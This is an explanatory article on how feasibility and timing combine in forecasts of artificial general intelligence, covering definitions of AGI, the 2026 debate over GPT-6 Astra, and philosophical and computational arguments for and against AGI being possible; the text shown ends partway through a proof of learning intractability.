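# Feasibility and likelihood in forecasts of artificial general intelligence

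## What "feasible" and "likely" mean in a forecast of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Narrow systems do one kind of work, such as playing chess or transcribing speech. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 in a discussion of automated military production, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized it around 2002. Several companies, including OpenAI, now pursue AGI as a stated goal.

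A forecast of AGI usually pairs a probability with a date, such as a 50% chance by 2050 or a 10% chance within ten years. The probability depends on both feasibility, which is whether people can build such a system at all, and timing, which is how soon they will build it if they can. People easily confuse the two when arguing about AGI. They may then mistake a good argument that AGI is possible for an argument that it is near, or a good argument that it is distant for an argument that it will never come.

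### Senses of "possible"

The sentence "AGI is possible" can stand for claims of very different strength:

- The idea of AGI contains no contradiction, unlike the idea of a largest prime number.
- No law of physics stands in the way.
- Some method would produce AGI, whether or not anyone has found it yet.
- Present methods would produce it, given more computing power, data and refinement.
- Somebody could afford it, because the hardware, energy and labour would cost no more than a company or a state can raise.

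In ordinary engineering, some of these claims can be true while others are false. A perpetual-motion machine involves no logical contradiction, but it would violate the laws of thermodynamics. A railway tunnel under the Atlantic would break no physical law, but nobody can pay for one. The human brain, the usual existence proof for general intelligence, is evidence that such intelligence is logically and physically possible, but it doesn't provide a design for AGI or an estimate of what building it would cost. A researcher who thinks that large language models (systems like ChatGPT, which learn from huge quantities of text) will never reach AGI rejects only the claim about present methods, and may still expect another method to work.

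AGI is feasible in principle if logic, mathematics and physical law allow it. It is practically feasible if people can obtain the knowledge, money, hardware and time needed to build it. Practical feasibility is more useful to a forecaster, because people will never build AGI if it is feasible only in principle.

Even a claim that AGI is practically feasible doesn't include a date. A forecast that someone will build AGI by year t adds that people will choose to do the work and finish it in time. A forecast that people will use AGI widely by year t adds that they will also release it, buy it and fit it into their work.

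### The arrival probability

Let f be the probability that AGI is practically feasible, and let G(t) be the probability that it arrives by date t, given that it is feasible. The probability that it arrives by date t is then

F(t) = f × G(t).

Strictly, there is a second term for the case in which AGI is not feasible, but it is zero because AGI could not be built in that case.

Suppose two people both put f at 0.95, but for the next ten years one sets G at 0.05 and the other at 0.6. The first gets a likelihood of 0.95 × 0.05, or about 5%, and the second gets 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%, a twelvefold difference despite their agreement on feasibility. If G stays at 0.6 and f drops from 0.95 to 0.5, the likelihood falls from 57% to 30%, a drop of less than half. Among people who think AGI is probably feasible, then, arguments about feasibility cannot account for very large differences in likelihood over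 the next decade. Such arguments can account for a very large difference if someone believes she has a near-proof of impossibility, because with f at 0.05, even a G of 0.6 yields only 3%.

The multiplication gives the wrong result if "feasible" means one thing in f and another in G. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure that AGI is feasible in principle, and 80% sure that, if it is, people can attain the knowledge and hardware to build it. Her f for practical feasibility is 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79. If she instead multiplies 0.99 by a G that already assumes AGI can be built in practice, she overstates her forecast by a quarter.

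G(t) cannot fall as the deadline moves later, but it need not rise to 1, because people leave some feasible things undone. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, for example, though Apollo showed that people can. War, a lasting ban or human extinction could end AGI research, and so could a loss of interest if narrower systems proved good enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by language models and checked by humans, lists conditions that could bring another "winter" in AI research: a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. Most of these would slow G's rise or cap it, but a technical plateau that no further work could overcome would count against f.

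If G levels off at 0.9 and f is 0.95, F never exceeds 0.855. The remaining 14.5% consists of a 5% chance that AGI is infeasible and a 9.5% chance that it is feasible but people never build it. A forecaster who gives AGI a fair chance of never arriving may therefore have few doubts about its feasibility.

### What counts as AGI

Both f and G(t) depend on the definition of AGI. Sarma and colleagues collect eight definitions from the forecasting literature and industry. The table lists each with its likely effect on a forecast.

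| Definition | What the system must do | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Economic task completion | Perform most economically valuable work at or above human level | Turns on which work counts and on how much is "most" |
| High-level machine intelligence (milder version) | Carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human | Relatively early, since the rival is a typical worker |
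| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | Later than for a typical worker |
| Cognitive equivalence | Match a well-educated adult across ten domains of cognition | One weak domain can hold the date back |
| Autonomous goal pursuit | Form and pursue complex goals without people specifying the method | May fall before or after broad skill at tasks |
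| Recursive self-improvement | Automate all or nearly all AI research and development | Possibly early, since it concerns one field |
| Automated science | Do novel research at expert level, from hypothesis to experiment | Later where physical experiments count |
| Transformative AI | Change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Usually later, since effects follow use |

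Some of these definitions are stricter versions of others. If every system that satisfies definition A also satisfies definition B, then A cannot be more likely than B by the same date. For example, a machine that beats the best professionals at all cognitive work also beats typical workers at it, so a forecaster cannot coherently give the expert standard a higher probability by 2035 than the typical-worker standard. Other pairs of definitions have no fixed order, because a system might, for instance, automate AI research and still be poor at teaching children.

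Cognitive equivalence has the advantage that it can be measured numerically. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human psychometric tests to ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. Sarma and colleagues report that on this scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with a severe deficit in long-term memory. The scale shows where progress is uneven, but the score is not a probability, and forecasters cannot infer from the rise how hard the last few points will be.

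High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has been defined in two ways. In an early survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, it meant machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human. In the later surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues, it means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is far more demanding. Sarma and colleagues use both definitions, and at one point attach the milder one to results from a later survey. Wording can change forecasts greatly, as the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues put full automation of labour 69 years after HLMI.

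Crowd forecasts show a smaller gap of the same kind. One copy of the question list on the forecasting platform Metaculus gives a median date of September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one, a gap of about three years. A copy from July 2026 gives August 2028 and October 2032, a gap of about four. The weaker standard is a fixed list of tests, including a 75th-percentile score in SAT mathematics, and the stronger one also includes robotics.

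### Capability, deployment, transformation

A forecast must also specify which event it is dating. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. Capability is reached when the first system with the relevant ability exists, probably inside the company that made it. Deployment comes when people build that ability into widely used products and work practices. Transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become measurable at scale. For any one system the stages come in that order, so by any given year deployment is no more likely to have happened than capability, and transformation is no more likely than deployment.

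Computer scientists tend to forecast what AI will be able to do, while economists tend to forecast its economic effects. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major effect on jobs until 2045" may both be right.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the gaps will be long because AI, like earlier general-purpose technologies, will spread only as fast as people and institutions change. Sarma and colleagues cite the essay and two studies in economic history for the example of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. The gains took so long because electric motors helped little until factory owners rearranged the work around them.

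Against this, Sarma and colleagues point out that software spreads through the cloud almost immediately, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that a capable enough AI might help with its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts people who tried a product, whereas the electrification figure measures output after firms had reorganised. AI could gain users quickly and still take a long time to raise output. The possibility that AI speeds its own adoption is a more serious objection, because electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them.

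Interest rates offer one way to watch for the transformation stage. In an interview for *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Basil Halperin estimated that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real interest rates. Investors who expected AI to bring growth of 10% would therefore push real rates to about 10%. Rates have risen three to four points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to spending on data centres, and they barely moved after the latest model release. These movements are evidence of what investors expect AI to do to the economy, but they provide little evidence about whether a sufficiently capable system already exists.

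### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate a computer and complete long office and programming tasks. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived, but gave no definition. In March his test had been the ability to create a $1 billion company, which Roytburg notes he did not mention this time.

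Anyone who had forecast AGI by the end of 2026 now had reason to ask whether the forecast had come true.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports Astra's results alongside that definition: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests automating multi-step workflows. These scores do not compare Astra with paid workers, so they cannot establish whether it outperforms people at most work, but they make it hard to argue that it already does.

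ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into small game worlds without instructions, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% when its hidden reasoning between moves was also preserved. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed goals.

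The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage use a list of ten feats, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Marcus thinks Astra might manage one or two. The consultancy Forrester objects, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, that several of the feats look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is fair for the screenplay, since very few well-educated adults could write one.

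Forrester calls Astra "competent AGI". Its analysts judge by learning, collaboration and tool-building, but they concede that Astra's learning lasts only for a session, its collaboration is unreliable and it needs close supervision, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*. The AGI Society found the published evidence insufficient to support the claim, partly because nobody has reported comparable tests for some abilities. Astra may have those untested abilities, so the disagreement is about missing evidence as well as the definition of AGI.

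By Forrester's definition, AGI has already arrived, so f is 1 and there is no date left to estimate. By the charter's definition, or Marcus and Brundage's, the forecast is still open. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that no definition is stable enough to support a judgement either way. If she is right, a forecast of "AGI" without further specification can never be scored.

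Prediction markets avoid this problem by naming an event that anyone can check, but this changes the question. One market, as copied on Struct, pays out if OpenAI or an official representative announces by December 31, 2026 that the company has created AGI. OpenAI made no such claim in its launch materials. When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes. Traders in that market have to judge whether a company president's personal belief, voiced at a press briefing, counts as an announcement, which tests of Astra's abilities can't settle.

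## The case that AGI is possible and will come if research continues

The case that AGI is possible starts from the human brain, which has general intelligence and evolved without a designer. Supporters argue that people could copy the brain or produce general intelligence through engineering. They also claim that continued research eventually produces any technology that is possible.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the arguments from copying and from evolution premise by premise. His main subject is an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, but the explosion first requires AI at least as intelligent as an average human. This standard is close to the milder definition of high-level machine intelligence and well below the stricter one.

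### The argument from brain emulation

An emulation, in this argument, is a simulation of the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

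Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. His main reason for premise 1 is that every other organ of the body appears to be one. He supports premise 2 by arguing that people can in principle simulate physical processes as closely as they like, and that their ability to simulate living systems keeps growing. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, because an emulation reproduces human behaviour and he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. Whether the emulation would be conscious is a separate question, as it is for most forecasts of AGI, which concern what a system can do.

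"Before long" means "within centuries". Chalmers regards this as conservative, since other writers had predicted human-level AI within decades.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources, and others are motives, such as a loss of interest or a decision to ban the research. The definition has to be narrow, because if any obstacle counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be only that AI will come unless something stops it. If well-funded researchers tried for centuries in peacetime and failed because the brain was too hard to emulate, premise 2 would be false, since no defeater would have caused the failure. Shortages are a borderline case, because one that no society could overcome would count against feasibility and lower f, while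 one that a richer society could overcome would only delay AGI and lower G(t).

Premises 1 and 3 support f, and so does premise 2 without the words "before long". Those words concern G(t), as do wars and bans, which would stop people from building something they were able to build. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all three together 0.9³, or about 73%. Their f can be higher, because another method might work if emulation fails. Chalmers also lists artificial evolution, machine learning (which produced large language models) and direct programming, and he doubts only the last.

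### Does a brain show only that biological intelligence is possible?

A critic can accept that the brain is an existence proof but argue that it may show only that biological intelligence is possible, because brains are living tissue, grow inside bodies, and learn for years among other people.

The usual reply comes from the theory of computation. One computer can imitate another by reproducing its steps, even if their hardware is quite different. The physical Church–Turing thesis extends this idea to nature, claiming that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute any function that a physical system can. If the thesis is true, and the brain produces behaviour by computing such a function, a suitable program could produce the same behaviour without living cells. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, take the thesis as the basis for emulating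 brains, but point out that it does not show the computation to be feasible in practice.

Nobody has proved the thesis, and some people who argue that AGI is impossible think the brain does something no Turing machine can do. Chalmers answers that AGI would still be possible, because engineers could build artificial systems that use the same natural processes. Such a system might not be a computer in the ordinary sense, and the rapid progress of computers would then be poor evidence of how soon people could build one. The conclusion that AGI is possible fails if some nonphysical process affects behaviour and people cannot reproduce it. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, sees little evidence for such a process but does not consider the matter settled.

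An emulation would also come to behave differently from the brain it copied, because even three connected neurons can be chaotic, and a tiny error in the starting state would grow. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that real brains contain a lot of noise and still work. If the model's errors were smaller than that noise, the emulation would behave in a way the original might have.

Chalmers addresses the role of bodies and upbringing in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), where he suggests emulating the surroundings along with the brain. This seems likely to add little to the computation needed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, less than a ten-millionth of their estimate for simulating a brain down to the electrical behaviour of its cells.

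### The emulation roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom examined premise 2 of the emulation argument as a claim about engineering. Their report grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. They divide the task into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model. They also list what must be true for the plan to work, so that experiments can show it to be wrong.

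The plan requires researchers to know what the parts of a brain are, how they connect and how each responds to signals, but not to understand how the parts together produce intelligence. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers uses this point against the engineer Igor Aleksander, who had argued that people could not design a system more intelligent than themselves without a complete psychology of their own minds.

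The most testable assumption is "scale separation", which means that small-scale events hardly affect large-scale behaviour. Physicists can predict a laser beam's behaviour without following each atom because lasers have this property, which turbulent fluids lack. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains have it, so that a simplified model above some level of detail gives the right behaviour. They accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if this assumption were proved false. That would not rule out AGI by other methods.

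The level of detail also determines the cost. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated when $1 million would buy enough computing power to simulate a human brain in real time, first from the trend in supercomputers and then from the slower trend in ordinary computers.

| What the model includes | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
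| Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| The above, plus metabolic chemistry | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| The above, plus states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

Most workshop participants expected one of the first three levels to be enough, though two thought that early emulations might need detail down to protein complexes or finer. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that if electrical models are enough, human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century. On the trend for ordinary computers, this holds only for a very expensive project, since a budget of $1 billion moves the date from 2068 to 2049.

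The dates in the table are for hardware alone and assume that computing power keeps getting cheaper at the old rate. A team would also have to image an entire brain at a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres and infer from the images how each neuron and synapse behaves, which still needed a "research push" in 2008. The figures are also old, and Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, refers to many technical advances since then and plans a revised edition.

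The roadmap makes premise 2 more credible by replacing "we will be able to do this" with a list of tasks, none of which breaks a known law of physics. It supports f most strongly under mild definitions of AGI. A copy of an ordinary brain would match an ordinary person, but if it ran on a million dollars' worth of hardware, it might well cost more than the worker it replaced and so fail to meet the stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence.

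### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's other argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, by mechanical and non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution did this, people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Natural selection has no foresight, whereas engineers can plan, borrow ideas and abandon a bad design. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared building intelligent machines to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

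*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two arguments from evolution. The argument from evolutionary algorithms holds that people will be able to rerun the relevant part of evolution on computers. The argument from problem difficulty is vaguer, and holds that if a blind process found a design for intelligence, good designs cannot be very hard to find, and engineers will probably find one by some means.

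The argument from evolutionary algorithms is limited by the computing power available. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in all living animals at around 10²⁵. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution within a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. With a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, even the low figure was about a century away. Engineers could save a lot of computation by selecting only for intelligence, since natural selection also acts on traits such as resistance to parasites, but the saving might be a factor of 10⁵ or of 10²⁵, and nobody knows how to narrow that range. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the saving would be enough.

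The argument from problem difficulty avoids this calculation, but it assumes that engineers can solve any problem that evolution solved without extraordinary luck. Evidence for that assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as the record of AI research. Someone who is confident that engineers can solve even problems that evolution failed to solve doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

### The selection problem

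Both arguments also assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. Its appearance on Earth does not prove this, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence appeared. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, everyone who looks into their own origins will find that it evolved.

How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. One of them learns that her room is among the first ten. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she reasons as if she were a random draw from all the people who exist. All of them are in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but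 only 1% are if it landed tails, so she should now think heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, she also treats her existence as evidence for outcomes with more people. She then starts out thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads, and learning her room number makes the two equally likely.

The Self-Indication Assumption, which favors hypotheses on which more observers exist, almost completely restores the evolutionary argument. There are far more observers if intelligence evolves easily, so someone who began with even odds should end up thinking easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the alternative in which intelligence has a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of evolving. Fossil evidence could never provide this much certainty, which is a reason to distrust it. The assumption also implies that anyone who gives any chance at all to the existence of infinitely many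 observers like herself should be certain that they exist.

With self-sampling alone, the fact that humans evolved does not help the argument, because observers were bound to find that intelligence had evolved among their own ancestors. The argument has to rely on evidence they were not bound to find, such as intelligence that evolved elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches. Such convergent evolution is evidence against the idea that simple nervous systems could evolve into those of quite clever animals only through extraordinary luck.

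The evidence from animal intelligence has limits. Octopus brains may work in a way that cannot scale up to human-level thought, just as a chess program cannot grow into a general reasoner. Octopuses and other intelligent animals inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor, so the evolution of nervous systems could have been a fluke. No other living species has reached the human level, but this is only weak evidence of difficulty because the first species to reach it may prevent others from doing so.

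The timing of human evolution provides further evidence. Suppose that intelligence requires a series of "hard steps", each of which would on average take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps in time t is proportional to tⁿ. The Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left, so humans appeared about 80% of the way through its habitable period. Among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share on which it evolves that early is therefore about 0.8ⁿ. For seven steps this is 21%, which agrees with a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that Shulman and Bostrom cite. For twenty steps it is about 1%. So evolution probably did not need dozens of hard steps, and under this model it is unlikely that more than one occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged.

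However, a few hard steps could make intelligence very rare, and the late date of human evolution suggests that it is. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, humans should have found themselves on a younger planet. The physicist Brandon Carter saw no reason to expect the typical time for intelligence to evolve to match a planet's habitable life, so he argued that it is probably much longer.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects do not severely weaken the evolutionary argument. They find strong support for it under the Self-Indication Assumption, and mixed or perhaps moderate support under self-sampling alone. In his reply, Chalmers accepts that the doubts about selection effects are serious and relies mainly on emulation, with evolution as a secondary argument. That seems right, because whether people can copy the brain does not depend on how lucky its evolution was.

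### From possible to eventually built

The step from "people can build AGI" to "people will build it" requires a premise about how technology develops. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) provides one, the technological completion conjecture. According to this conjecture, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops.

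Bostrom compares the space of possible capabilities to a large box, and research effort to sand poured into it. Where someone pours the sand determines which corners fill first, but the whole box fills if she keeps pouring. Funding decisions likewise affect the order in which capabilities arrive. A neglected capability comes later, once general advances have made it achievable with little effort.

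"Possible" here means consistent with physical law and material constraints. Someone who thinks AGI is possible in this sense and accepts the conjecture must set f at 1 and expect G(t) to approach 1 as long as research continues. This is a bold claim, and Bostrom names two ways it could be false. A technology might be too difficult for people ever to master, in which case f is lower than the conjecture implies. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, in which case G(t) levels off below 1.

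The best evidence for the conjecture is that technical knowledge has accumulated over most of recorded history. But this record is selective, because it includes only the capabilities that people obtained, and nobody has a list of the possible ones they will never reach. The conjecture is also about capabilities rather than particular machines, so it could hold without anyone building AGI if a collection of narrow systems could do everything people wanted from AGI.

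The condition that research continues is easier to meet than it sounds, because it covers science as a whole, not just AI research. If AI researchers lost interest for a generation while computers and brain scanners kept improving, their successors would find the work easier.

A permanent, worldwide ban on AGI is a greater threat to the conjecture, because the rest of science would continue, as the conjecture requires, but AGI would not be built. Such a ban would have to last indefinitely, even as the work became cheaper and easier to hide. Chalmers thinks it is not obvious that prevention would succeed for that long. Cadets and staff he spoke with at the US military academy at West Point agreed that their government would not try to prevent AGI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

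If people recovered from a collapse of civilisation, AGI would only be delayed, but extinction would rule it out. These risks matter more the longer AGI takes to develop. If each century carried a 10% chance of ending research for good, research would have a 73% chance of surviving three centuries and a 35% chance of surviving ten. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) makes the same point about Chalmers's larger conclusion that superintelligence will come absent defeaters, arguing that its likelihood depends on how likely the defeaters are.

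### Where the dates come from

The conjecture includes no date for AGI. The evolutionary argument includes the timeframe "before long", but the hundreds of millions of years that evolution took do not show how long engineers would need. The physicist David Deutsch holds that AGI is possible but that nobody can predict when it will arrive.

In his reply, Chalmers estimates that emulation will take until the end of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections well, another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third century for the body and its environment. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and says they are not science. He is a little sceptical of the much earlier date that Sandberg and Bostrom derived from hardware trends.

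In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He thought that software was the main bottleneck, that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that the failure of earlier optimistic predictions called for caution. These are judgements about the state of AI research in 2010, and neither figure follows from his premises. Later research can therefore overturn these judgements without affecting either argument.

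Forecast dates for AGI have since moved much closer. Sarma and colleagues report that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the main AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. The existence of the brain cannot support a date that early. If a forecaster spreads a 90% chance of AGI evenly over three centuries, the next ten years get 3%. Chalmers's arguments don't require an even spread, but a forecaster would need evidence about the pace of AI research to put more of the probability in the next decade.

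## The case that AGI is impossible or out of practical reach

Arguments against the feasibility of AGI differ greatly in how much they rule out. Some critics hold that no computer could ever match a human mind. Others accept that a computer could, but think that nobody will find the right program in a realistic time, or that nobody will want to pay for it. Many sceptics claim only that language models are the wrong method.

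*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts such claims using the theory of computation, which studies what computers can calculate and how much time and memory they need. The paper covers whether language models can produce language at a human level. The table lists its five categories and how each claim would affect a forecast of AGI.

| Claim | Effect on the forecast if true |
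|---|---|
| Human-level language is not a computational process at all | f is near zero for any computer |
| No computer can compute it | f is near zero for computers, though another kind of machine might work |
| A computer could do it, but only in an astronomical time | f is near zero |
| Language models could not learn it from a feasible amount of data | G(t) falls for near dates, and f falls only if other methods would fail too |
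| Language models are too simple to represent it | The same |

Many of the arguments Guerzhoy examines are about what models can learn, even when they sound like stronger claims. Large neural networks can represent a very wide range of functions, so a critic who says language models lack something, such as an understanding of cause and effect, usually has to show that training could not produce it.

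### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that a formal system cannot prove every true statement of arithmetic if it is consistent, covers basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a machine could list. For each such system, he showed how to construct a sentence, G, that amounts to the claim that the system cannot prove G. If the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

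In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no machine can equal a human mind. A computer that proves theorems by fixed rules is equivalent to a formal system. If someone claims that such a computer equals a human mathematician, the mathematician can construct the computer's Gödel sentence, G. According to Lucas, she can see that G is true but the computer cannot prove it, so the two are not equal. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and concluded that the brain relies on a physical process that no computer can simulate.

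The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already identified the main weakness in this argument in 1960. The mathematician can see only that the Gödel sentence G is true if the system is consistent, and the computer can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she would have to know that the system is consistent, and she can't know this about a program complicated enough to reproduce her own reasoning, especially since that reasoning includes mistakes. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns only what they can establish beyond doubt. His argument is therefore about an ideal mathematician, but AGI only has to match real ones.

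Even if Penrose's argument succeeded, it would apply only to ordinary computers. According to Guerzhoy, Penrose allows that cognition may be computation in a broader sense than a Turing machine's. In that case, as Chalmers argues, engineers could build artificial systems that use the same natural process as cognition.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion without relying on Gödel's theorems in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and body, and that nobody can model such a system well enough for a computer to reproduce what it does. In their view, the parts of such a system and their interactions keep changing, its behaviour depends on context, and its past is not a representative sample of its future. They conclude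 that a model that fits the old data will fail in new situations.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument is strongest against exact prediction, which AGI does not need. Weather is a complex system, and no model can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next spring, yet weather models produce realistic storms. A machine could likewise behave intelligently without predicting what any particular person would do. It also does not need to model a brain, just as an aeroplane does not need to model a bird. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that every route to general intelligence requires an adequate model of human intelligence, and the complexity of humans does not establish this.

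Landgrebe and Smith also made a more testable claim in a 2019 paper, that for mathematical reasons no one can program a machine to master human dialogue in its full generality. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat with a person and a language model simultaneously for five minutes, then decide which was the person. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to adopt a persona, they chose it 73% of the time. Five minutes of small talk falls well short of full generality, so this result doesn't refute the claim, but few people in 2019 would have expected a machine to do so well if mastering dialogue were mathematically impossible.

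### The intractability theorem

A problem can have a solution that no computer could find before the Sun burns out. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n². They call it intractable if no method does, as when the time must grow like 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n² is ten thousand and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

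van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. They accept that cognition is a form of computation, and so that some program for it exists. Their claim is that nobody can find one in a realistic time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes and can use any machine learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues turn her task into a mathematical problem called AI-by-Learning:

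- A distribution D supplies pairs, each consisting of a situation s and a behaviour b. A string of n binary digits describes the situation.
- For each situation, some set of behaviours Bₛ, out of all possible behaviours B, counts as human-like.
- Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a limit K, that picks a human-like behaviour with probability at least |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If a quarter of all behaviours are human-like, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², a program that succeeds 25.01% of the time is good enough. Dr. Ingenia's probability of finding such a program can also be tiny, within the same limit. Van Rooij and colleagues chose these low standards because if even this task is intractable, building a convincing human-like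 system must be harder still.

The proof connects AI-by-Learning to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets samples of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single binary digit. It is guaranteed that either some efficient program of at most a given size k predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size does more than negligibly better than a coin toss. The solver must decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions.

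The rest is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle. Give its samples to M, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, with k as the limit on program size.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples. Repeat the process enough times to make bad luck unlikely, and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".
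5. This procedure is fast and almost always right, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So M cannot exist.

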